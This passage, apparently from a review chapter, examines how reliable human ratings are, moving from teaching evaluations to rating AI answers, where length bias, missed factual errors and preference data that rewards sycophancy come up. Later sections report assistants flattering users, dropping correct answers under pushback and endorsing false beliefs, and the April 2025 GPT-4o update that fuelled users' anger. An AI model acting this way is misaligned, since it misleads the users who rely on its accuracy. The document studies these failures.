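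Wanous, Reichers and Hudy tested this view on job satisfaction. They combined 28 correlations between a single question about overall satisfaction and a longer scale, from 17 studies with 7,682 people. The average correlation was .63, or .67 after correction for random error in the scales. They used the attenuation formula in reverse to estimate the reliability of the single question. If the question and the scale measure the same thing, only random error in the question can keep the corrected correlation below 1, so the question's reliability is .67 squared, or .45. If they measure slightly different things, that difference also lowers the correlation, so the reliability must be higher. A true correlation of .9, for example, would imply a reliability of about .55. Their estimates ranged from .45 to .69, depending on the assumptions.

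Bergkvist and Rossiter (2007) reported that single questions predicted outcomes as well as longer scales did. Their claim covers concrete concepts, where the rater knows exactly which object the question is about and the attribute has one clear meaning. The intention to buy a product is a standard example. Further questions about it mostly repeat the first. This repetition raises the scale's internal consistency (how closely the answers to its questions agree), which researchers can mistake for validity.

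In reply to Wanous and his colleagues, *A caveat on using single‐item versus multiple‐item scales* applied their method to people's belief that the world is just. It gave qualified support to single questions for homogeneous concepts but not for relatively complex ones. Another test, with 562 teaching and administrative staff at two Canadian community colleges, estimated the reliability of a single question at .45 for overall job satisfaction and only .21 for job dissatisfaction.

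An AI system's answer meets the first of Bergkvist and Rossiter's conditions, because annotators can see exactly which text they are rating. Its overall quality doesn't meet the second, because annotators can interpret quality differently. When someone asks about a worrying symptom, for example, one annotator may look mainly for accuracy and another for reassurance. Whether the answer tells the user to see a doctor is much less open to interpretation, so one question is probably enough to measure it.

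### One teacher, several qualities

Researchers who study student ratings have disagreed for decades about whether to report one score or several. Herbert Marsh developed a form, Students' Evaluations of Educational Quality, that measures several aspects of teaching separately. Marsh (1984) reviewed the research in *Students' Evaluations of University Teaching* and concluded that class-average ratings are multidimensional and reliable. A teacher can be well organised but hard to approach, and an overall score would hide the difference. Marsh and Hocevar (1991) later used the form to follow many teachers over 13 years.

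Abrami and d'Apollonia, who also supported student ratings, were more cautious about separate scores. Writing with Rosenfield in 2007, they warned against indiscriminately using ratings of specific dimensions to decide how effective a teacher is, as quoted in the University of Pittsburgh's *Overview of research on evaluating teaching* (2023).

Part of this disagreement comes from the different uses of ratings. A teacher who wants to improve needs to know whether students are unhappy with the explanations or the marking. A promotion committee has to turn several scores into one decision. The right weights depend on the course, since rapport probably matters more in a seminar of 12 than in a lecture for 300. An overall question lets students adapt the weights to the course, but the committee doesn't know what weights they used.

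Asking separate questions doesn't guarantee separate judgements either, because a general impression can influence ratings of specific qualities, which is called a halo effect. This may be why Greenwald and Gillmore's students rated even the classroom equipment higher when they expected a better grade. Cannon nevertheless concludes in *How reliable are Student Evaluations of Teaching?* that ratings are informative about different aspects of teaching and can help staff diagnose problems. Wongvorachan, Bulut and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating the validity of the student perspectives of teaching survey* that treating student ratings as one dimension may compromise their validity.

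However, separate scores have not clearly predicted learning better than a single overall score. In the larger studies that Uttl and colleagues reanalysed, ratings of preparation and organisation correlated less strongly with exam results than overall ratings of the instructor did, although the two kinds of rating came from different collections of studies.

### How far repeated ratings agree

Estimates of the reliability of student ratings differ widely because researchers repeat different parts of the measurement. Wanous and Hudy (2001), in *Single-Item Reliability*, examined a single question about teaching effectiveness in 10,682 classes with 323,262 students. They considered .80 a reasonable minimum for the reliability of class averages. *Reliability of single-item ratings of quality in higher education* (2004) reported .92. These figures suggest that a class average contains little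 random error.

Buchanan, Miranda and Stephens (2025) found much less agreement when they compared different classes taught by the same person, using more than 30 years of ratings from a large public university in the United States. Student Voice AI, a company that sells tools for analysing student feedback, summarises their results in *When are student evaluations of teaching actually reliable?*. Even when an instructor taught the same course more than once in a semester, the ratings correlated at only about .50. Agreement also declined slightly over the decades, and ratings were no more stable for instructors whom students considered fair.

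The two sets of results are compatible. Wanous and Hudy's methods compare the same students' answers to different questions. If a class is cheerful or has a few disruptive members, this may affect all the answers, so the methods count it as part of the stable score. It becomes a source of error when the same instructor is rated by another class. A promotion committee wants to know about the instructor rather than one group of students, so .50 is the more relevant figure.

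Individual students' ratings agree with one another much less than class averages do. In *Student Evaluation Of Teaching And Matters Of Reliability*, Clayson found that answers to different questions were highly consistent, but that students agreed with one another no more than by chance. Averages can still be fairly stable when individual agreement is very low, as long as it is above chance.

The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k ratings when one rating has reliability r:

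reliability of the average = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

If one rater has a reliability of .40, 40 per cent of the variation in single ratings comes from stable differences between the things rated, and 60 per cent comes from random error. Averaging four raters keeps the 40 but divides the 60 by four, to 15, so the reliability of the average is 40/55, or .73. By the same calculation, even a reliability of .10 would rise to .77 in a class of 30 students, and a committee that averages four of a teacher's classes could raise Buchanan and colleagues' .50 to .80.

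The formula assumes that raters' errors are unrelated, so it counts everything their ratings share as part of the stable score, whether or not it relates to quality. The same is true of answers to different questions. If the answers to five questions about a teacher all correlate at .50, their average has a reliability of .83, even if they share only a halo effect.

### What averages and comparisons remove

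Suppose that quality accounts for 15 per cent of the variation in single ratings of AI answers, raters' shared preference for long answers accounts for 25 per cent, and random error accounts for the remaining 60 per cent. Suppose also that length and quality are unrelated. The reliability of one rating is again .40, but most of the agreement among raters comes from their preference for long answers.

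| Number of raters | Reliability | Correlation with quality | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .40 | .39 | .50 |
| 4 | .73 | .52 | .67 |
| 9 | .86 | .57 | .73 |
| Very many | 1.00 | .61 | .79 |

Adding raters raises the ratings' correlation with quality, but never above .61. It raises their correlation with length in the same proportion, so a developer who hires more raters also measures length more precisely.

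Rater leniency also affects scores. In the simplest model,

score = q + l + e

where q is the answer's quality, l is the rater's leniency and e is random error. If one person rates two answers, the difference between the scores is

(q₁ + l + e₁) − (q₂ + l + e₂) = (q₁ − q₂) + (e₁ − e₂)

An advantage of asking one annotator to choose between two answers is that the annotator's leniency affects both equally and cancels out. If two people each rate one answer, the difference in their leniency remains and can put the worse answer ahead. Suppose one answer is 5 points better than another, random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 10 points, and leniency varies between annotators with a standard deviation of 12 points. The better answer gets the higher score about 64 per cent of the time if the same person rates both, and about 59 per cent if different people do.

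A comparison doesn't cancel a liking for a feature of the answer itself. If every rater adds b points for each 100 words, and the answers have lengths w₁ and w₂ in hundreds of words, the difference becomes

(q₁ − q₂) + b(w₁ − w₂) + (e₁ − e₂)

Suppose b is 2 points per 100 words, and the first answer is 4 points better but 300 words shorter. The expected difference is 4 − 6, or −2, so most raters will choose the second answer. The same reasoning applies if raters favor a confident tone instead of length.

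A third influence is a rater's personal liking for a particular teacher or answer. *How reliable are students' evaluations of teaching quality?* separated these influences in 4,224 ratings by 480 students. Differences between students, which correspond to leniency, mattered about as much as differences between teachers and courses. But the largest part of the variation came from how particular students responded to particular teachers. Having one rater compare two answers doesn't remove this influence, because the rater may like one of them for personal reasons. Averaging over many raters removes it if their tastes differ.

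Comparisons also don't show whether the chosen answer is good, and both answers may be wrong. A developer who wants to keep scores can instead correct for differences in annotators' leniency by having each annotator rate many answers and subtracting that annotator's average from each of their scores.

### Lawyers comparing and scoring legal work

*JudgmentBench* tested comparisons and detailed scoring in law. It is hard to find a criterion for quality in this field, because a strong brief can lose when the facts are against the client. The researchers therefore built differences in quality into the answers.

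Claude Opus 4.6 received instructions to write excellent, good or intermediate work for 30 realistic legal tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause or analysing a court order. The instructions set the same level for six qualities, including precision, completeness and analytical depth. The model wrote 50 versions for each task and level. An experienced lawyer confirmed that the differences resembled those in junior lawyers' work.

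Fifty-one lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, then judged the answers, alternating between two methods. For one task, they saw three answers, one from each level, and chose the better answer in each of the three pairs. For the next, they scored three answers with a rubric that experts had written for that task. Answers gained points for substance, structure and style, and lost points for faults such as invented material.

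| Outcome | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | .91 | .15 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The first row measures single judgements, and the second pools many lawyers' judgements on each task. In the comparisons, each pair of levels received about 17 judgements. If each judgement had an independent 67 per cent chance of being right, a majority of 17 would be right about 93 per cent of the time, so pooling turns a modest advantage into an almost perfect ranking.

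The rubrics may have done badly because they measured other things. About three quarters of the time, two answers from different levels received the same points on a given criterion. The experts hadn't written the criteria with the six qualities in mind, so the rubrics could have measured something useful that the instructions to the model barely changed. The result shows that comparisons recovered this particular difference better than these rubrics did.

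Length is a more serious problem. The excellent answers were typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones, and a lawyer who always chose the longer answer would have favoured the higher level 99.3 per cent of the time. To test how much length mattered, the researchers asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their pairs again. They kept the excellent answer but had the model rewrite the lower-quality one so that it was now longer by the same number of words it had been shorter. If the excellent answer had 1,200 words and the other 700, the new version would have about 1,700.

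The lawyers had originally chosen the excellent answer in 70.3 per cent of these pairs. After the reversal, they chose it in only 43.7 per cent. The researchers split the original advantage with a simple model, in which Q is the advantage from everything except length and L is the advantage from being longer:

before = 50% + Q + L = 70.3%

after = 50% + Q − L = 43.7%

Solving the two equations gives L = 13.3 percentage points and Q = 7.0, so about two thirds of the original 20.3-point advantage was associated with length. The remaining 7.0 points are uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.7 to 13.2.

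The lawyers were not necessarily biased towards length, because a longer legal analysis may cover more exceptions and be more useful, and the rewritten answers may have improved when the model added material. However, the size of the length gap made little difference in the original comparisons. Lawyers favoured the higher level 64.0 per cent of the time when the gap was smallest and 65.7 per cent when it was largest. They may have responded mainly to which answer was longer.

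Under this model, comparisons would favour the excellent answer about 57 per cent of the time if length were balanced. That is much closer to the rubrics' 54.2 per cent, although the two figures come from different sets of answers and the rubric scores may also have depended on length. Rubrics also record why one answer scored higher, which a developer can check.

A smaller study gives some support to simple scales. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues had groups of five people judge eight texts from four language models, with each group using a different method. All the methods ranked GPT-4 first overall, but the order of the other models varied. Direct scoring took 26 minutes on average and pairwise comparison took 61, because eight texts form 28 pairs. Popp and colleagues estimated that a large enough study of the four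 models would cost 169 euros with direct scoring and 3,673 with comparisons. Estimates from such small groups are rough. The number of pairs helps explain why comparisons were slow here but fast for the lawyers, who had only three pairs per task.

### How many raters a text or audio answer needs

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, measured how the reliability of ratings of AI answers grows with the number of raters. They chose 100 prompts from PRISM, a public collection of conversations between people and language models, with two answers to each. Some participants read the answers and others heard a synthetic voice speak them, and all rated the answers on a slider from 1 to 100 that didn't show the number. After exclusions, 94 people remained, and about nine rated each answer in each format.

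| Format | Reliability of one rater | Reliability of about nine raters |
|---|---|---|
| Text | .24 | .74 |
| Audio | .31 | .81 |

The figures for nine raters are what the Spearman-Brown formula predicts from those for one. The difference between text and audio could be due to chance. Broukhim and colleagues recommend at least three or four raters for moderate reliability. By the same formula, a reliability of .90 would take about 29 raters for text and 20 for audio, so each further improvement takes more additional raters than the last.

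Two biases appeared in both text and audio. Participants rated the answer they saw or heard second about 2.6 points higher. They also rated longer answers higher, and this effect was about 40 per cent larger for text, perhaps because listeners cannot see at a glance how long an answer is. A developer can cancel the order effect in the average by showing each answer second to half of the raters, but this does not remove the effect of length. The study had no independent measure of quality, so some of the longer answers may also have been better.

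The two groups agreed on the better answer for only 53 of the 100 prompts, which is close to chance, though they agreed more often when both saw a large difference between the answers. Their averages could still be reliable because the reliability figures, .74 and .81, describe ratings across all 200 answers, and some prompts may have attracted better answers than others. Raters can agree on such large differences and still disagree about two similar answers to the same prompt. A reward model has to distinguish between answers to the same prompt, so the figures may overstate how useful nine ratings are for training.

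Broukhim and colleagues also suggest that developers could save money by hiring fewer raters for prompts where a language model gives two answers very different scores. A single human rating matched the full group's choice for 76 to 78 per cent of these prompts, compared with 49 to 52 per cent of prompts where the model's scores were closest. However, the method only predicts whether raters will agree, and they could still be wrong when they do.

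### Ratings that express no preference

All these calculations assume that raters have an opinion to express. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that raters often don't. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. These people apparently had no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

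Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from preferences that people construct on the spot. Someone who rates a neutral answer about a controversial celebrity may consider it balanced one day and evasive the next. Both judgements are sincere, but each depends on what the rater thinks of first. Other ratings result from confusion about the task, and some express a real preference. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should treat these cases differently, for example by discarding non-attitudes and improving the question where people construct their preferences.

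To look for non-attitudes, the researchers searched PRISM for cases in which one person had rated the same answer more than once. They found 44 with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale, and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One annotator had rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. These 44 cases cannot show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The classification also depends on the researchers' view of whether anyone could have a real preference about such a reply.

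In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, 16.7 per cent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a rewording of it at 0.

The less consistent half of the annotators also rated requests as 13.2 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 per cent of requests. These annotators lowered the average rating as well as adding noise to it, whereas purely random answers would mostly add noise.

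The new verdicts after filtering may not be better than the old ones. The data contain no independent criterion for harm, so the consistent annotators may simply have been stricter. The scale could also produce part of the pattern, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has less room to be inconsistent than someone who uses the middle of the scale and can vary in both directions. Removing annotators at random would also change some verdicts where the majority was narrow. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such a filter would improve a reward model.

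They also point out that consistency checks cannot detect an annotator who always interprets a question differently from how the designer intended. Someone who takes "helpful" to mean "detailed" may give the same answer the same score every time. An annotator who never notices a false fact in a fluent answer may also give it the same high overall score every time.

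## Crowd workers' overall scores and the factual errors they miss

An overall score can reflect a factual error only if the rater notices the error and cares about it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested both conditions with crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. Developers have since replaced the models in the study, so its error rates don't describe current assistants, but its findings about raters may be less outdated.

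### How much each error lowers the score

The researchers collected 900 texts from four language models and from human writers. Each text summarised a news article, described a product or explained how to do something. One group of crowd workers scored the texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important, imagining they had made the request themselves. A different group looked for ten kinds of error, including false statements, refusals of reasonable requests and inconsistency with the request, such as a summary that changes a figure from the article. With quality checks, this produced 4,440 annotations.

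Hosking and colleagues then used the marked errors to predict the overall scores:

predicted score = b − w₁x₁ − w₂x₂ − … − w₁₀x₁₀

Here b is the score of a text without errors, each x is 1 if the crowd marked a given kind of error and 0 if it didn't, and each w is the number of points that error takes off the score. The weights come from Lasso regression, which penalises large weights and sets weak ones to zero.

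Refusals had the largest weight in the Lasso model. Factual errors and inconsistency also lowered the score, but by much less. Four of the ten kinds of error had a weight of zero, though raters may still have marked texts down for them. These errors appeared in less than 1 per cent of texts, and in the standard form of Lasso, the chosen penalty would set the weight of an error that rare to zero unless it lowered the score by about a full point. The penalty cannot explain why refusals outweighed factual errors, because refusals were rarer and the penalty therefore shrank their weight more.

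A single overall score can conceal differences in how often models make particular errors. People who gave only an overall score rated Falcon 40B and MPT 30B almost equally, at 3.79 and 3.76. But the error checkers found inconsistency in 8.1 per cent of Falcon's answers and 3.1 per cent of MPT's, and also marked Falcon down more often for irrelevance and bad formatting. When the checkers gave overall scores, they rated MPT higher, at 3.77 to Falcon's 3.66.

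The checkers' overall scores generally followed the marked errors more closely. Hosking and colleagues attribute this to priming, meaning that a list of errors made people give those errors more weight. Part of the closer match could also arise because the same people supplied both the scores and the error marks, so someone who disliked an answer could have given it a low score and marked more errors in it.

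### Answers to the wrong question

To see whether the crowd workers were paying attention, the researchers sometimes showed them an answer that the same model had written for a different request. Workers rated this mismatched answer below the other one more than 97 per cent of the time.

The mismatched answers also provided a test of the halo effect. A description of a kettle is irrelevant to a news story, but that doesn't make the description false or self-contradictory. The crowd workers rightly marked mismatched answers as less relevant, and didn't mark them more often for repetition or refusal. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradiction in them, although they were told to judge each kind of error separately. A general impression that the answer was bad seems to have influenced these judgements.

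Some workers may instead have taken "factually incorrect" to mean that the answer was wrong for this request. The instructions excluded that reading, but people often skim instructions. If the halo effect is the explanation, it influenced judgements that take work to make properly. A worker can notice repetition in a list just by reading it but has to look up a date to find out that it's false, so a worker in a hurry has more reason to guess about facts from the overall impression.

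The workers were probably in a hurry. Hosking and colleagues told them to check facts with Wikipedia or Google and paid them £0.60 for each pair of answers. Median pay came to more than £13 an hour, so the typical worker must have spent less than three minutes looking for up to ten kinds of error in two answers.

### Confident and hesitant answers

In a second study, the researchers varied the style of the answers by giving the models hidden instructions to sound unsure, sound authoritative, use simple words as if speaking to a child, or use technical language like an expert. They replaced the human texts with answers from Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF. Separate groups of crowd workers scored overall quality, marked errors, and rated how assertive and complex each answer was, producing 7,200 annotations of 1,500 answers.

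The instructions might also change how many errors the models made, so Hosking and colleagues checked 300 answers themselves for each kind of error. The table leaves out refusals, which rose from 3.5 to 24 per cent of answers when the models were told to sound unsure.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistency, crowd | Inconsistency, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
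| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Sound unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Use simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Use technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

In every answer style, crowd workers reported far fewer factual errors than the researchers did. The gap was largest for authoritative answers, where the researchers found errors in about one answer in four and the crowd workers in about one in 45. In the unsure answers, the crowd workers reported more errors than usual, although the researchers found fewer. These answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be false.

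The figures compare overall rates, so they don't show whether the crowd and the researchers marked the same answers. Some of the crowd's extra marks on hesitantly worded answers may have been on correct ones. In that case, the wording would have made people more suspicious without making them better at finding errors.

The researchers also widened the gap by how they combined the crowd's verdicts. They took the most common verdict of four workers and counted a tie as half an error. If each worker independently spotted 30 per cent of the errors, this rule would record only about 22 per cent of them. Individual workers may therefore have spotted somewhat more errors than the table shows.

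Judging from the percentages, the researchers themselves checked only about 50 to 60 answers in each style and found factual errors in 14 of 57 authoritative answers and 6 of 48 unsure ones. The gap between crowd workers and researchers was about 17 points larger for authoritative answers than for unsure ones, with a rough 95 per cent interval from 2 to 32 points. The gap differed by only about 6 points between authoritative and ordinary answers, which could easily be due to chance. The study is therefore better evidence of a difference between very confident and very hesitant answers than of an effect from making an ordinary answer more confident.

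Hosking and colleagues also knew what they expected to find when they annotated the answers, and they could tell which ones sounded confident. If they looked harder for mistakes in those answers, they would have exaggerated how many errors crowd workers miss in them. They acknowledge that their annotations are not strictly unbiased, but call them a useful estimate of the true error rates.

*Style Over Substance* (2023) found similar carelessness about facts. In the study, crowd workers and experts compared answers that differed in length, grammar and accuracy, and the crowd workers gave similar scores to answers with and without factual errors. The scores were on the Elo scale, which converts choices into numbers much as the Bradley-Terry model does. The crowd workers' scores ran from 926 to 1086, which means they would prefer the highest-scoring kind of answer to the lowest about 72 per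 cent of the time. The experts' scores ran from 832 to 1162, which corresponds to about 87 per cent.

People do better when accuracy is the main difference between two answers. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested annotators on pairs of long answers, one of which had been given one to three wrong names, numbers or dates. Annotators chose the more accurate answer in about 63 per cent of pairs and the less accurate one in about 19 per cent, and called 18 per cent a tie. Excluding ties, they chose correctly about 77 per cent of the time.

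### The correlation between assertiveness and quality

Crowd workers' ratings of assertiveness correlated at .68 with the overall quality scores that other workers gave, and ratings of complexity correlated at .53. Raters may reward a confident tone, or better answers may sound more confident, since a writer who knows how to make sloe gin can give quantities instead of being vague. Hosking and colleagues say they cannot determine the direction of the effect.

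The wording of the question may also explain some of the correlation. The workers who rated assertiveness were asked how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, under the heading "Persuasiveness". People tend to find a good answer persuasive, so the two ratings may partly measure the same thing.

The researchers controlled the hidden instructions, so they could also compare scores between styles. Authoritative answers scored slightly higher than ordinary ones, and unsure answers scored lowest. But the instructions changed the content along with the tone. When Command 52B, a model from Cohere, was instructed to sound unsure about sloe gin, it wrote that it knew little about the subject and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. That answer would deserve a low score in any tone. To isolate the effect of tone, researchers have to change the wording and keep the content the same.

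### Newer experiments on confident wording

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, to write step-by-step explanations of moral judgements about pictured situations. They put errors into some explanations by leaving out a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They then varied the tone at random by swapping words such as "might" and "definitely", which hardly changed the length. Each of 800 crowd workers saw one explanation, said whether it contained an error, and rated their agreement and trust from 1 to 7.

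| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement with the judgement | Trust in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

People reported fewer errors when the explanation sounded confident, and a statistical model that allowed for differences between situations supported this. The percentages of workers reporting errors appear to include explanations without planted errors, for which 15.5 per cent of workers still reported one. The drop in reports therefore probably combines missed errors with fewer false alarms, although the effect was strongest for explanations with a missing step. Overall, workers noticed missing steps only 39 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for contradictions.

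Tone did not detectably change agreement or trust, which are closer to an overall score. This qualifies the conclusion that raters reward assertiveness. Confident wording may help an answer's ratings mainly by making its errors harder to notice, since workers who reported an error in a flawed explanation gave an average trust rating of 1.99, compared with 3.12 from those who missed it. Moral judgements about pictures are also a special case, because workers may have reported an error only because they disagreed with the verdict.

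Other experiments suggest that hedging lowers reliance on AI answers more reliably than emphasis raises it. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 people to judge factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI answer. Beliefs changed most after detailed answers in a plain tone, without hedges or phrases like "undoubtedly". Very confident answers also moved people's beliefs, but led fewer people to change sides. The AI was always right about the factual claims, so people who followed it became more accurate, and the experiment could not show whether a confident tone makes errors harder to notice.

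Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, report that people rely even more on plain statements than on emphatic ones. They also prompted GPT-4o to express its certainty on a multiple-choice test, and about 15 per cent of its most strongly worded answers were wrong across five languages, and 11 per cent in English. Its strongly worded answers were slightly more accurate than its others, so readers had some reason to trust them more. Two Llama models were about equally accurate however certain their wording was.

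It is therefore reasonable to prefer confident answers when more confident wording means an answer is more likely to be correct. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this in a joint task between a person and an AI system. When the researchers hedged all the wrong contributions and no others, people accepted 34 per cent of the wrong ones instead of 59 per cent, and acceptance of correct contributions hardly changed. But people also followed misplaced hedges. When the system hedged according to its own uncertainty, 13 of the 42 hedged contributions were correct, and acceptance of those 13 fell from 87 to 49 per cent.

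Length has a similar effect on people's confidence. In a study by Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, 301 people read a model's explanations and estimated the chance that its answers were right. Longer explanations raised these estimates even when they did not make the answers more accurate. People's estimates became more accurate when the wording of the explanations matched the model's internal confidence. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that longer responses can also contain more errors in long-form text, because models add speculative details.

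People find it hard to tell a misleading assistant from an accurate one, even without a change in wording. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss difficult reasoning questions with an assistant that argued for either the right or the wrong answer. Students who never learned the correct answers were persuaded 48 per cent of the time by an assistant that had always been wrong and 38 per cent of the time by one that had always been right. Among students who got feedback after each conversation, the figures were 21 and 67 per cent. Annotators who receive no feedback on facts are in much the same position as the students who never learned the answers.

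The newer work supports part of the 2023 result. Hedging makes people more doubtful, and confident wording can make them report fewer errors, but wording more emphatic than a plain statement doesn't consistently make an answer more persuasive or better liked. None of these experiments repeats the whole comparison, with overall scores and verified errors, on the assistants of 2026, and several used models as old as GPT-4V and GPT-4o. Readers' habits may have changed less than the models have, but trusting confident answers does less harm when fewer of them are wrong.

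### What training may do to confidence

If raters miss errors and dislike hedging, training on their ratings could teach an assistant to guess. Suppose a plain answer scores 4.0, hedging lowers the score by 0.3, and an error in a plain answer lowers it by 1 if the rater notices. If raters notice only a fifth of errors, a plain answer that is certainly wrong still averages 3.8, more than the 3.7 for a hedged one. If they notice four fifths, a hedged answer scores higher on average once the chance of error exceeds 37.5 per cent.

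Hosking and colleagues looked for signs of such an effect by comparing Llama 2 with Cohere's Command models, which were also fine-tuned on preference scores but without the same kind of reinforcement learning. Llama 2's answers sounded more assertive than Command answers with the same quality score. The models came from different companies and differed in size and training data, and any of these differences could explain the result. Hosking and colleagues call the result preliminary and suggest a comparison that starts from equivalent models.

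*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested reward models more directly, by attaching random confidence scores to answers. Every reward model tested preferred answers with high stated confidence, to varying degrees. A number attached to an answer is a cruder signal than an assertive tone, but because the scores were random, the preference can't be explained by the more confident answers being better. The paper also found that models trained with RLHF overstated their confidence on five datasets.

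In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), reward models favoured vague answers and jargon-filled answers considerably more than people did. Developers can also overcorrect for such biases. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared reward models' scores for correct answers to mathematics questions with their scores for wordier versions that were equally correct. An older model scored the wordier versions higher, while some newer ones scored them lower.

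## Agreement and praise from assistants that users rate

The crowd workers in these experiments mostly rated answers to other people's questions, so they had no personal interest in hearing praise. Users often ask an assistant about their own essay, business plan or quarrel with a friend, and may rate it higher for taking their side. Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean an assistant's tendency to agree with or praise the user at the expense of accuracy.

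### How users and annotators differ

The conditions for the grading leniency effect all hold when users ask an assistant for an opinion on their work, in some ways more fully than in a classroom. A student rates a whole term of teaching, whereas a user may rate a single message containing little except the verdict. A college can also cap average grades, but nothing limits an assistant's praise unless the developer trains a limit in.

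However, praise from an assistant is worth less than a high grade, which goes on a student's record. Someone who has to submit an essay has good reason to want to hear about its faults beforehand, and may rate a critical answer highly.

Annotators may choose the kinder of two comments on a stranger's essay even though they have no stake in it, because criticism sounds rude or because they assume the user would prefer the kinder comment. They may also share the user's mistaken belief and prefer the answer that repeats it. A developer can tell annotators not to reward unearned praise, but has no such control over users who press a thumbs-up button. Some annotators fall between these two groups, because their instructions ask them to imagine that they wrote the request.

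### What early preference data rewarded

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants for sycophancy and looked for its cause in human preferences. The assistants gave more positive feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions when the user claimed to like them or to have written them. They also abandoned correct answers easily. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

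Later models behaved similarly. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which users stated an incorrect belief about the answer to a question. Models from seven families agreed with the belief 63.7 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 46.6 to 95.1 per cent.

To find out what raters had rewarded, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowd workers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's views. The researchers then predicted people's choices from these features:

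P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)))

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight of that feature. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a sum of visible features in place of the hidden scores. It correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of choices left out of its training data, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

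People were more likely to prefer answers that agreed with the user and answers that were truthful, but no single feature changed the chance that they preferred an answer by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences had the largest effect, followed by authoritativeness, empathy, relevance and truthfulness. Authoritativeness came first in some repeat analyses that left out part of the data.

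The top rank is less striking than it sounds, partly because Sharma and colleagues measured agreement with stated views and with implied views separately, then reported the combined effect. This gave agreement an advantage over features measured only once. Matching a user's preferences is also often good service. A vegetarian who asks for a recipe should get one without meat, but the analysis would count that answer as a match, just as it would count an answer that endorsed a false belief.

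The group therefore also tested agreement with beliefs they considered false. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the idea that the sun looks yellow from space, and had a model write 4,096 persuasive answers agreeing with each one. They then kept the answer that a reward model scored highest. The answer about the sun claimed that NASA's cameras have filters that make it look white.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored these sycophantic answers higher than a bare contradiction, such as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me", 95 per cent of the time. Much of that difference may have arisen because the sycophantic answers included an explanation. When the correction also explained the mistake, the reward model usually scored the correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45 per cent of the time. Five crowd workers also judged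 each pair without internet access, and they usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions.

These crowd workers were judging replies to other people's false beliefs, so their choices show how well outsiders can recognise a persuasive falsehood, but not how much people like to hear that they are right. The results for the hardest misconceptions are uncertain because Sharma and colleagues ranked difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each statement being true. Statements that were true, or at least debatable, would therefore tend to fall in the hardest group. That group includes the claim that learning foreign languages improves critical thinking, and the researchers acknowledge that some items may be factual.

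### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released and quickly withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed the model's memory of users and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes they together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

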